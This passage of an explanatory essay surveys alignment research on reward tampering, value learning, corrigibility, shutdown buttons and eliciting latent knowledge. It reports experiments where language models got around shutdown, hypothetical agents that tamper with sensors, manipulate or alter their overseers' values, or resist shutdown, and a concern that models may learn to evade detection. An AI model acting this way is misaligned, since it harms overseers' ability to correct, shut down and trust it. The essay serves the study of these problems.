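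I think this seriously weakens the premise that agents choose whatever they expect to score highest, at least as a description of trained systems. But it doesn't tell a designer how to produce an agent that cares about warm rooms. As long as repairs are the only way to get a warm reading, an agent that cares about the room earns the same rewards as one that cares about the reading. Once the flame becomes available, the agent that cares about the reading earns more. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a related point about evidence. An agent that receives a large reward may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

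A defender of the reply can answer that the order in which an agent learns things matters. An agent that learned to care about warm rooms before it knew anything about its rewards might go on caring about them and steer its later training accordingly. It isn't clear that neural networks are so sensitive to that order. To check whether the plan had worked, the designer would also have to look inside the trained agent and tell whether it cares about the room or the reading, so she would still need to find the variable.

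### Attempts to do without latent states

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposed that an AI should take whichever action its user would most approve of. The user judges the action itself, so the AI doesn't plan to get approval later. If the boiler controller described both its options to a judge who understood them, she would expect a warm room with probability 0.9 from the repair and 0.1 from the flame, and would approve the repair. The controller wouldn't need a variable for the warmth of the room, because the judge would use her own concept of warmth. Christiano argued in *Act based agents* that this approach also tolerates some misunderstanding, since an AI with only the vaguest idea of humans could guess that a user wouldn't approve of being killed.

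The drawback of rewarding approval is that the judge has to understand the actions. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth found that having people rank an AI's possible actions works only if they can work out the consequences, have an accurate world model and have concepts that fit what the AI proposes. A judge who knows nothing about thermometers might approve of "recalibrating the sensor by local heating" without realizing that it would distort the reading. Demski added that an AI that plans ahead has obvious advantages over one that seeks approval for each action, and that rewarding approval requires trusting the AI's learned model of the judge.

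That model again refers to a latent state. The judge can't review every action, so the AI has to predict what she would approve of, and her recorded approvals include some she gave by mistake. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) describes the hope that such an AI wouldn't lie to its supervisors because they wouldn't want it to. What they would want is a fact about their minds, but the AI observes only what they write or click. Still, one person's opinion of an action may be easier to point to than everything she cares about.

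Another approach is to make the agent myopic, or shortsighted. Cohen and colleagues discuss this among several recent proposals to stop agents from interfering with their rewards, and raise concerns about each. An agent that cares only about the next hour's reward has no reason to spend a week gaining control of the reward system. But if the boiler takes a day to repair and the flame takes a minute, a controller with a one-hour horizon gets no reward for starting the repair and a reward of 1 for using the flame. So a short horizon rules out slow tampering and slow honest work, but not quick tampering. The designer could reward each hour's progress on the repair, but then someone has to judge whether the work made a warm room more likely. This is again approval of single steps, with the same demands on the judge.

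The most familiar solution is to give the judge more information, and even fairly poor information can be enough. Suppose she gets a camera that catches the flame with probability d, and she gives the controller nothing when she catches it. The flame then earns 1 − d on average, so the repair is better when d exceeds 0.1. If she also deducts 1 point for cheating, d only has to exceed 0.05. But she has to do this well against every trick. One that she catches only 2% of the time still earns 0.96 on average after the deduction, and a controller that searches harder will find more tricks. Demski pointed out that nobody can list them all in advance, especially if the agent keeps learning and its judge doesn't. The judge could get help from AI assistants or ask the controller itself, but an AI trained on her judgments might learn to report what she would believe.

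Given a complete record of actions and observations, a suitable reward does exist in principle. Everitt and colleagues noted that if some fixed way of acting reliably does the job, a reward function can reward the agent only for acting in exactly that way. For example, it could reward the controller for repairing the boiler and ignore the thermometer. Such a reward doesn't refer to the room, but they admit that a designer who could write it could usually just program the behavior.

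Good behavior can also mislead a judge. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think an ordinary evaluation before release can rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

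## Learning human values from behavior

The boiler controller went wrong because its designer picked a poor target in advance. In value learning, the AI infers the target instead. It treats a person's utility function as unknown, estimates it from what she does or says, and then tries to satisfy it. Such a controller might watch an engineer for a winter, see that she always repairs the boiler, and conclude that she cares about the warmth of the room.

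### Working backward from actions

The best-known method is inverse reinforcement learning. It turns reinforcement learning around, starting with behavior and looking for a reward function that would explain it. The search needs an assumption about how people turn wants into actions. The simplest assumption is that they always choose what is best by their own lights, but people make mistakes, so many algorithms assume a noisy version called Boltzmann rationality:

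P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(b))

Here P(a) is the probability that a person takes action a, and Q(a) is the total reward she can expect if she does. The sum runs over all the actions b available to her, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option.

Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time. If β is 2, tea must be worth 1 point more to her than coffee, because e²/(e² + 1) is about 0.88. If β is 1, the gap must be 2 points. Her choices determine only the product of β and the gap. A β of −2 fits equally well, but then coffee is worth 1 point more to her and she usually picks the drink she likes less. Algorithms exclude this case by assuming that β is positive, which is sensible but isn't something they learned from her choices.

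Usually, then, many reward functions fit the same behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under the standard assumptions this ambiguity does no harm if the AI uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it. They found no such guarantee for new environments. For instance, an AI that watched the engineer and concluded that she wants a warm reading would do well until it had access to a flame, which it could use to heat the thermometer directly.

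Skalse and Abate also found that some small errors in the assumptions can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, an algorithm may be slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future or what her actions lead to. A smoker who gives little weight to the distant future may dread lung disease, but an algorithm that assumes she is patient will conclude that she hardly minds it. It will make the same mistake about a smoker in 1930 if it assumes she knew the risk.

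In an assistance game, the AI learns what a person wants while helping her. They share one reward function, but only she knows what it is. The AI therefore has a reason to watch her, ask questions and hold back when unsure, since acting against her wishes lowers its score. It still has to assume something about how her actions reflect her wishes, so it can make the same mistakes about smokers.

### Opposite values that fit the same behavior

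These algorithms assume in advance what form people's mistakes take. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that plentiful data and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to learn the mistakes and the values together.

In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and must call or fold. She holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, so she has a full house. Of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob could be holding, only the other two tens would beat her. Bob has been playing very confidently, but Alice calls. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him with a big win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

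These invented numbers make the comparison exact. If Alice wants money, calling is worth 1 point if she wins and -1 if she doesn't, and folding is worth 0. If she wants Bob to win, the signs are reversed. If she judges by his manner, she thinks there is a 0.8 probability that he has the tens.

| What Alice wants | What she goes by | Value to her of calling | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The cards | +0.998 | Calls |
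| Money | Bob's manner | −0.6 | Folds |
| Bob to win | The cards | −0.998 | Folds |
| Bob to win | Bob's manner | +0.6 | Calls |

Her call rules out two of the four possibilities, and she has opposite values in the two that remain. Anyone who knew how she forms her beliefs could work out what she wants, and vice versa, but neither can be worked out from the call alone.

In real life, Alice's friends could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but they would be assuming that she acts sensibly when she has the facts. The general proof does not make that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for everything that turns a person's wants into actions, including her biases. A person with planner p and reward function R behaves as p(R). The two suppose that an AI already knows her behavior π in every possible situation, so more data can't help, and that it looks for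 pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner ignores its input and always produces π. If a planner p and a reward function R produce π, so do their opposites. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function and then applies p. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. So a person who is good at getting what she wants behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and is equally good at defeating herself. If an AI can't exclude any reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest shortfall that any behavior could have under any reward function.

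Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Reversing two signs takes almost no extra code, so a preference for short programs can't distinguish a pair from its opposite. It also favors uninformative pairs, such as a planner that ignores its input and a reward of zero for everything. They conjecture, based on informal arguments, that an account people would recognize is longer, because it would need to include the details of every bias a person has. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The other results assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short.

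The theorem doesn't rule out value learning, since people guess each other's wishes every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake. Nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone. The weak assumption that people don't systematically work against themselves is enough to exclude the reversed pair. It is harder to tell which of a person's lapses are mistakes and which reveal what she wants, and the smoker example shows that a small error there can matter a great deal.

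Looking inside Alice's head might help show what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote two short programs that model how she decides. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below a half. A reader of the programs could tell which Alice wants money, provided that the variable labeled as her chance of winning stands for that. A brain has no such labels, so finding Alice's beliefs in her neurons is much like finding what represents the diamond in a program that predicts a webcam's images.

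### People one never affects

Even if the AI has all the right assumptions and Alice reasons perfectly, her behavior doesn't reveal all of her values. Let h be the happiness of a stranger whom none of her choices will ever affect, and let w be how much she cares about it. Her expected utility then includes w·E[h], which is the same whatever she does, so it cancels out whenever she compares two options. She would make the same choices if w were 5, 0 or −5. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth uses such strangers to show that even an ideal Bayesian agent's behavior doesn't fully determine its values. This matters because the AI may well be able to affect the stranger, and then it needs to know at least whether w is positive.

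People's behavior also depends only on their estimates of the world. A woman who leaves her husband alone because he looks content would do the same whether she cared about him being content or only about him looking content.

She could simply tell the AI that she cares about strangers. But speech is behavior too, and people sometimes say such things to seem kind, so the AI needs normative assumptions to interpret what she says. Offering her hypothetical choices would reveal more in principle, because some theorems in decision theory derive an agent's utility function from its choices. But as Demski points out, they need far more choices than anyone could make. The statistician Leonard Savage's version requires preferences among all possible ways of assigning outcomes to states of the world. These include a bet that gives her a happy marriage if it rains on Tuesday and a broken leg if it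 doesn't.

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that human values have a rational structure in which a few values generate many others, and he proposes using this structure to infer some values from others. For instance, an AI that saw Alice care about everyone she meets might infer that she cares about people she will never meet. This inference is plausible for strangers who resemble her acquaintances. The approach is less helpful where people disagree about how their values extend, as they do about animals, and it rests on another normative assumption, that Alice's values have this structure.

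### A utility function the AI can't apply

Suppose inference succeeds completely, so an AI knows that a group of people want to be rid of depression and exactly how much they want it. Demski's example shows that they may still not get what they want, because the AI can understand depression in more detail than they do but have no variable for it.

Bad sleep, low mood, tiredness, poor concentration and loss of interest tend to occur together. One model explains these symptoms with five links, one from a hidden cause to each symptom. Another has no hidden cause and links every pair of symptoms, which makes ten links. The first is shorter and easier to use, so a brain has reason to prefer it even if the second is more accurate. In the example, the people use the first model and the AI uses the second.

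For the people, removing depression and removing its symptoms for good are nearly the same thing. In the AI's model, they can differ. One drug might suppress all five symptoms but leave the links between them intact, so that all the symptoms return when the patient stops taking it. Another treatment might break the links, so that a bad night no longer brings on a low mood, but leave the patient sleeping badly. The people's utility function doesn't determine which treatment removes more depression.

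Wentworth suggests that the AI treat the two models as languages, find the most faithful translation between them, and pursue the translated values. In *The Pointers Problem*, Demski objects that a good translation may not exist, and that the AI should then fail gracefully. De Blanc's formula would instead have it act on the least bad translation. Wentworth expects that a good method could report an error in such cases. Demski also objects that the people being helped have no strong reason to want a translation. If they don't trust the AI's model, they gain little from seeing their values restated in it.

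Demski's own proposal starts from what those people can judge. They can't follow the AI's model, but they can form beliefs about whether it is good at recognizing depression, as they do with doctors. He imagines a psychiatrist who also has a doctorate in research psychology, philosophical training and a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. A patient might trust this psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed she is more than her own. Demski would hold an AI to a similar standard. According to people's own beliefs, its estimates must correlate with depression itself, as they conceive of it, and not just with their estimates of it, which an AI could match by fooling them.

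This assumes that people are better at judging experts than at judging depression, which is often true, partly because doctors have track records and colleagues who can contradict them. But people can be wrong about which AI to trust, and an AI that searched for ways to win their trust would again be manipulating a measure instead of improving what it measures. The AI also has to estimate depression from a model that doesn't contain it. Demski's standard lets people reject a bad mapping between the AI's model and their own, but it doesn't produce a good one. He adds that the mapping may be unnecessary if people can become confident that the AI's overall policy does good, or if they would endorse giving up the concept of depression for a better one.

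A third answer is to give the AI people's values and also their prior, the beliefs they start with before seeing any evidence. Demski argues that an AI with a person's exact utility function can still make plans that look terrible to her. If the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and she doesn't, she will object to any plan that depends on the cheese. If she instead trusts the methods the AI used to form its beliefs, an AI that started from her prior would trust them too, so she would lose nothing by giving it her prior. Many readers dislike this idea because human beliefs are often inconsistent and wrong. Demski replies that the AI should use the prior people would endorse on reflection, and should likewise revise their values in the way they would endorse when something they care about turns out not to exist. But nobody has a procedure for finding that prior, and people might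 not all endorse the same one. What they would endorse is also a latent fact about them, which the AI would have to infer from behavior.

Paul Christiano has proposed a way to approximate such a prior, and *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* presents a simplified version. Ordinary training favors whatever predicts the data, whether or not a person would have drawn the same lessons from it. Christiano's scheme searches instead for a set of notes Z that people can use, choosing the notes that maximize

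log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z)

The first term measures how plausible people find the notes before they see the data. Each term in the sum measures how well people who have the notes predict the answer yᵢ to a question xᵢ. For depression, xᵢ might be a patient's history and yᵢ the result of her treatment. The AI then learns to answer new questions as people with the notes would. The aim is to give the answers a person would give if she had learned from the same data as the AI.

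If the notes describe treatments in terms of depression, the AI's answers will too, and the mismatch disappears. But the scheme loses whatever the AI knows that nobody can put into usable notes. A search for notes that people find plausible may also turn up notes that are merely persuasive. And the notes might be so extensive that people would need AI assistants they can trust to judge and apply them. The scheme's proponents regard it more as a research proposal than an algorithm.

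### Changing the values it is meant to learn

An AI that has learned someone's values and found them in its own model may still have the bad option of changing that person's values. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading. In the easy problem, the agent rewrites its own reward program. In the hard problem, the AI keeps its goal of satisfying a person's values but alters the person so that her values are easier to satisfy.

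Armstrong and Mindermann worked out when an AI that is unsure of a person's values would expect to score higher by changing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can either leave a woman to live as she chooses, which is worth 10 by her present values, or use drugs and propaganda to make her want only to do jigsaw puzzles. The puzzle life is worth 6 by her present values and 100 by her new ones. The AI is 95% sure that her present values are the ones that count, and gives 5% to the hypothesis that whatever she pursues after being changed is what she values. Changing her has an expected score of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7, compared with 10 for leaving her alone, so the AI changes her.

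An AI that was certain about her present values would leave her alone in this example, but only because she lives perfectly by them. If her own choices would earn her only 7 of the 10 available points, the AI would do better by overriding her and making her pursue those values without error. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this as the darker side of an argument that a robot serving people's preferences shouldn't blindly obey an irrational person. They concede that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, which most people would say the AI had violated. Milder cases already exist. A system that shows people manipulative advertisements may conclude from their purchases that they really like the products.

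Armstrong had studied a related problem two years earlier in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015). An agent that learns values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the learning. Armstrong wrote that the designer can solve this problem completely for an agent that assigns probabilities to different utility functions, though he thought such a design might be too restrictive. That design would not by itself help the woman with the jigsaw puzzles, because the AI in that example never distorts what it learns. It picks the action that scores best on average over the hypotheses it already has.

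Demski considers having the AI always serve the person's current values, so that it gains nothing by changing them. Its goal then shifts whenever she changes her mind, so it may undo its own work, though no more often than she undoes hers. If it instead keeps the values she had when she switched it on, its goal is stable, but it might resist when she later tries to correct it or shut it down. Both versions fail if the AI can influence the person whose values it reads. Demski's example is an AI that tries to do whatever an idealized human society would decide after long deliberation. To deliberate well, that society might simulate the real world, including the AI, and the simulated AI might then take control of the deliberation.

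Another remedy, which Demski thinks originated with Armstrong, is for the AI to delete manipulative influences from its world model before it plans. It then has no reason to manipulate anyone, because it plans as if manipulation had no effect. But this makes its predictions wrong. Suppose the AI deletes its manipulative influence on Sally, who built it, but not on Ben, who is just as easy to sway. When it speaks to both of them, its plan may depend on them reacting differently to a sentence when they will react in the same way. Someone also has to decide which influences to delete. A doctor explaining an illness and a con man both change what people want. To delete only the con man's kind of influence, the AI would need the human concept of manipulation somewhere in its own model.

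## Intent alignment and corrigibility

An AI may not need to learn everything a person values to serve them well. A good human assistant doesn't fully know her employer's values either, but she tries to do what he wants, asks when she is unsure, and stops when he tells her to. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) uses this comparison to define an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Christiano called this property intent alignment in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about alignment research.

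Christiano's definition of alignment concerns motives. If an assistant buys apples for an employer who really prefers oranges, Christiano still counts her as aligned, because she was trying to get him what he wanted. So an aligned AI can start out ignorant of its principal's tastes and learn them as it works. But Christiano called his own definition extremely imprecise, and he found the phrase "what H wants" (H is the principal) even more troublesome than "trying". He wrote that until this phrase is clarified, nobody will be able to build an AI that tries to do what its principal wants.

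Corrigibility is a related property. A corrigible AI cooperates when people try to correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four minimum requirements. The AI must tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or switch it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. When it modifies itself or builds other agents, it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it. Designers can't assume that an AI will meet these requirements, because an agent usually does worse at its current goal if someone stops it or gives it a different one.

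### Why a short pointer looks easier

In *The Pointers Problem*, Demski uses the name "compressed pointer" for a goal that refers to human goals without fully describing them, as when an AI aims to cooperate with those goals. The AI's own value function might be much simpler than a human's. The AI then faces the hard problem of wireheading, since it may gain by changing the people it serves.

Christiano (2017), in an essay also titled *Corrigibility*, thought that a crude model of a person would be enough here too, since it would predict that she wants her robot to turn off when she presses the off button and not to lie to her. An AI that is considering a plan because the plan would mislead her should easily predict that she would object. Yudkowsky had suggested that this only seems easy to humans. Christiano replied that judging whether a plan misleads somebody is simple compared with inventing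 the plan, and that AIs should get better at it as they become smarter.

Christiano also argued that a corrigible AI would help to repair its own flaws. An AI that has learned a distorted version of someone's values will tend to build successors with the same distortion. A corrigible AI that is slightly wrong about what its principal wants still knows that she would like it to correct the error. Christiano therefore compared corrigibility to a broad basin, meaning that an AI that starts roughly right tends to improve. In an assistance game, by contrast, a small error about the principal's values could make her and the AI adversaries.

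Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had relied on the same picture, argued in 2025 that it obscures how differently two minds can work inside even when they behave about equally corrigibly. An AI that is almost perfectly corrigible might need a different architecture to become fully corrigible, and a change that large could take it out of the basin.

### The concepts inside the pointer

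"Do what the manager wants and let her switch you off" is eleven words long, but only for someone who already has the concepts. For the boiler controller, the goal is as complicated as whatever those words correspond to in its world model. If the building's manager is its principal, the controller needs at least these:

- The principal: the manager herself, as distinct from anybody who has her password or can imitate her voice. When she leaves the job, the controller also has to know whether it now answers to her successor.
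- An instruction: something she tells the controller to do, as distinct from a joke, or a tenant's message saying "turn it off" that she has forwarded.
- The shutdown signal: a deliberate press of the button, as distinct from a cleaner's elbow. The controller must also know what counts as having shut down.
- Manipulation: keeping her up at night with frightening forecasts until she approves a plan, as distinct from warning her that the pipes may freeze.
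- Informed consent: she may click "approve" on a forty-page plan after reading two pages of it.

The controller has to infer what the manager meant and understood, so these are also latent variables, but a full account of her values would involve far more of them.

Language models have seen these words many times, but they don't always apply them as their users intend. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all since superseded, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut this rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell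 to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over all other instructions.

A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Thorstad takes this as a reason to doubt that the models were set on avoiding shutdown. They had two conflicting instructions and had to work out which the user cared about more. That is reassuring about their motives, but it also means a plain English sentence didn't reliably pick out what the user wanted.

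### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues studied a case simple enough to prove results about. An agent acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written two utility functions. U_N describes the agent's normal work and may contain mistakes, while U_S rewards shutting down. In the simplest combination, the agent gets U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does.

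The difficulty is deciding how much utility the agent should get from being shut down. Suppose, for illustration, that it gets 10 units from normal work and the programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5. By giving up 1 unit from its work, the agent can dissuade them, lowering the probability to 0.1, or provoke them, raising it to 0.9.

| Value of shutting down (invented example) | Do neither | Talk them out of it | Goad them into it |
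|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| Adjusted by utility indifference | 10 | 9 | 9 |

If shutdown is worth too little, the agent talks the programmers out of it, and if it is worth too much, the agent provokes them. Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong introduced, adds a correction to U_S that depends on the agent's first action a₁:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

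After any first action, the agent now expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to influence that. It still shuts down when the button is pressed, because f is already fixed by then and U_S favors shutting down. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes this as the simplest form of value learning from observation, since the agent learns from one press which of two goals to pursue.

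Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in their version. One is that the agent may not make the machines it programs respond to the shutdown button. For example, the agent might write the software for cranes on a building site. Making the cranes stop when somebody presses the button would lose 0.01 units of normal work, while letting them keep moving would lose 1,000 units according to U_S. The correction compensates the agent for the 1,000-unit loss, so the agent avoids the 0.01-unit loss and leaves the cranes running. Armstrong's version avoids this fault, but its agents act as if they held false beliefs and take bad gambles.

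The second fault comes from the concept of manipulation. To show that their agent wouldn't manipulate anyone, Soares and colleagues used a formal stand-in for manipulation, namely actions that set back the agent's normal goal and change the probability of a button press. This is close to the everyday idea of going out of one's way to influence somebody, though they knew the match wasn't exact. An agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent safe, and thereby reassures its programmers, fits the description without manipulating anyone.

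The description also misses plans that it should catch. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the coin, it expects 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses its own shutdown button when the coin lands tails. The correction makes a shutdown worth whatever the agent expects in the cases where the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, those are the cases where the coin lands heads, so the plan is worth 10. The agent gives up nothing by its own calculation, so the plan doesn't count as manipulation under the formal description, and the agent builds the arm.

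The example of an arm and a coin is harmless, but the same reasoning applies when the agent can't reach its own button. It could commit itself to doing damage whenever its results are disappointing, so that the programmers press the button in exactly those cases. Or it might change the programmers, if they would otherwise shut it down after something it regards as good news. The formal concept covered agents that accept a loss to influence the button, but not agents that gain from influencing it.

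Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin example, but they left this for later work. They were more pessimistic about adding penalties for deception and manipulation. An agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would search for ways to affect their beliefs that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build such an agent, even if its search would fail.

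Their model also builds in several concepts. It labels which final actions count as shutting down, and the agent directly observes whether somebody has pressed the button. Soares and colleagues admitted that labeling the shutdown actions is unrealistic. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it let go of its machinery at once, but if it dismantled everything first, parts of it would have to keep running for hours or days.

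### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms thinks the 2015 model went wrong by trying to attach shutdown to an unrelated goal. In 2024 he proposed making corrigibility the AI's only goal, so that it does useful work because its principal asks for it. In an interview with Robert Wilbin, Harms describes a corrigible agent as one that obeys the people in charge in careful, low-impact ways and reports anything that might be going wrong.

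Harms's attempt to formalize this starts with a measure of the principal's power. Her power is how good the outcome is by her values when those values guide her actions, minus how good it is by the same values when randomly drawn values guide them. In his example, a queen values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favorite 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. The average meal is worth 44.5 to her, compared with 13.3 if someone with random tastes ordered, so her power is about 31. Servants who never made mistakes would raise it to about 57. But if the servants read her face and always bring pizza, whatever she orders, her power is zero. She gets what she wants but has no control over the meal, and Harms didn't want an AI to treat people that way.

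An AI that maximized only its principal's power might give her new values. Harms therefore multiplied the gain in power by a second factor, which measures how similar her values are to the ones she would have had if the AI had done nothing. This is a flawed stand-in for not manipulating her. It penalizes the AI for telling her about the history of philosophy if she changes her mind as a result. It also discourages the AI from protecting her against other people's manipulation, because her values would then differ from what they would have been without its protection. To apply the factor, the AI must know roughly what her values are, as Harms has acknowledged. So although the proposal was meant to avoid learning human values, it still requires finding them in the AI's world model, at least well enough to avoid changing them.

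In 2025 Harms reported a worse flaw in the measure of power, which subtracts one term from another. The subtracted term covers imagined cases where the principal's actions match the values she has in those cases. In the other term, her actions and values usually differ. An AI could therefore get a high score by following her actions when they don't match her values and making the world as terrible as possible when they do. Real people's actions mostly do match their values, so the AI would ruin the real world. Harms considered deleting the subtracted term but found problems with that too, and recommended discarding the formula. He still thinks corrigibility is the right goal. As of his October 2025 interview with Wilbin, essentially nobody had tested the proposal empirically.

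### Agents that don't care how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes removing an agent's reason to resist shutdown without referring to people. He proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to get if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one. Thorstad objects that the theorem doesn't include anyone asking the agent to stop. A request is evidence that something may be going badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may also not want to disobey one. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat whatever it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. His answer is reasonable for an AI that recognizes a request and cares about the person making it, but a designer would have to ensure that the AI does both.

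Thornley's own solution, proposed in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. These agents would lack a preference between histories of different lengths, which is different from finding them equally good. Someone who finds two job offers equally good will take whichever one adds ten dollars, but someone who lacks a preference between teaching and farming may still lack one even if farming pays ten dollars more.

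Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 from a short run and 100 from a long run, the two are equally likely, and it can give up 1 unit of reward to make the long run 90% likely. An ordinary agent expects 55 if it does nothing and 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 99 = 90 if it makes the trade, so it makes the trade. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. The trade would leave it with 9 instead of 10 in a short run, or 99 instead of 100 in a long run, so it declines. Thornley proved that, with some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

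The training method lowers an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses histories of the same length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) tested it on simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to delay their own shutdown. The agents learned to vary how long they ran and to collect coins effectively at each length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to more capable learning agents and to language models. It also reports a test, unlike the training, in which the language models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. In all four models tested, training lowered the share of answers that did so. The share was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in models trained with an ordinary reward, and 17 to 27 points lower when influencing shutdown offered little benefit.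 This is some evidence that the behavior carries over to new situations, but the models were only answering questions about shutdown, and a drop of 5 points may leave most of the original tendency in place.

Thorstad's main complaint is about the cost. Cullen and colleagues measure neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths L, and usefulness by comparing the coins C that it collects with the most that anyone could collect in the same time:

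Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) · E(C | L = l) / E*(C | L = l)

where the sums run over the lengths l, and E* is the expected number of coins under the best policy for that length. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 10 in a long one. An agent that always chooses the long run collects 10, with usefulness 1 and neutrality 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two collects 5.5 on average, with usefulness 1 and neutrality 1. Both count as perfectly useful, although one collects almost twice as many coins. With two lengths the loss can't exceed half, but with ten it could reach nine tenths. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. The loss matters most for agents that often have a say in how long they run.

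### What proposals with fewer human concepts give up

Alexander Turner's attainable utility preservation also makes few demands on the AI's grasp of human concepts. The agent has its main reward R and a set of other goals, which can be random. For each of these goals i, it estimates Qᵢ(s, a), how well it could go on to achieve that goal after taking action a in situation s. It then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

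The second part penalizes any action that makes the agent much more or less able to pursue the other goals than if it had done nothing. Suppose the building's manager is about to switch off the boiler controller. If the controller does nothing, its average ability to pursue the other goals falls to 0.1. If it blocks the switch, its ability stays at 0.9, and it earns an extra 0.5 from its main reward. With λ = 1, blocking is worth 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the controller lets her switch it off. With λ = 0.5, blocking is worth 0.1, so it blocks her. In small gridworlds, Turner and his colleagues found that agents were cautious and still did their tasks even when the other goals were randomly generated.

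The controller in this example has no concept of the manager or of manipulation, only of its own abilities, which limits what the penalty can discourage. Frightening the manager into approving a bad plan might barely change the controller's abilities and so incur almost no penalty. But a large and welcome project, such as rebuilding the heating for a whole city, would probably change those abilities and incur a heavy penalty. The designer can reduce λ to allow the project, though this also reduces the penalty for blocking the switch.

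In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) goes further and proposes giving an AI the final goal of being shut down. If such an AI escaped people's control and could reach its off button, it would shut itself down. To get work out of it, people would presumably have to withhold the button, and somebody would have to judge whether the work was done. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent like this might do harm to make people shut it down, but Goldstein argues that the danger is less serious than it seems.

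These proposals replace human concepts with simpler ones, such as the length of a run, doing nothing, or being off. Simpler concepts should be easier to find in an AI's world model, but they can still be ambiguous. If an agent copies itself to another computer and the first computer then stops, it isn't obvious whether the agent's run has ended. The designer has to decide this and then find the right variable in the world model.

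The agents also need a goal to pursue while they run. Thornley's gridworld agents collect coins, which a program can count. A useful agent would need preferences about things like warm rooms or healthy patients, and the designer would still have to specify what those are. The proposals offer protection if she gets this wrong, provided that somebody notices and presses the shutdown button. But suppose the task she has actually given a controller is to produce a warm thermometer reading. The controller can be neutral about when it stops and still hold a flame to the thermometer, and the manager who checks the reading will see no reason to shut it down.

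## Eliciting latent knowledge

The building's manager could also ask the controller whether the room is warm. If a controller that was using the flame told her the room was cold, she would know to press the button. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this idea into the research problem of how to train a model to report what it knows about events that its sensors don't show.

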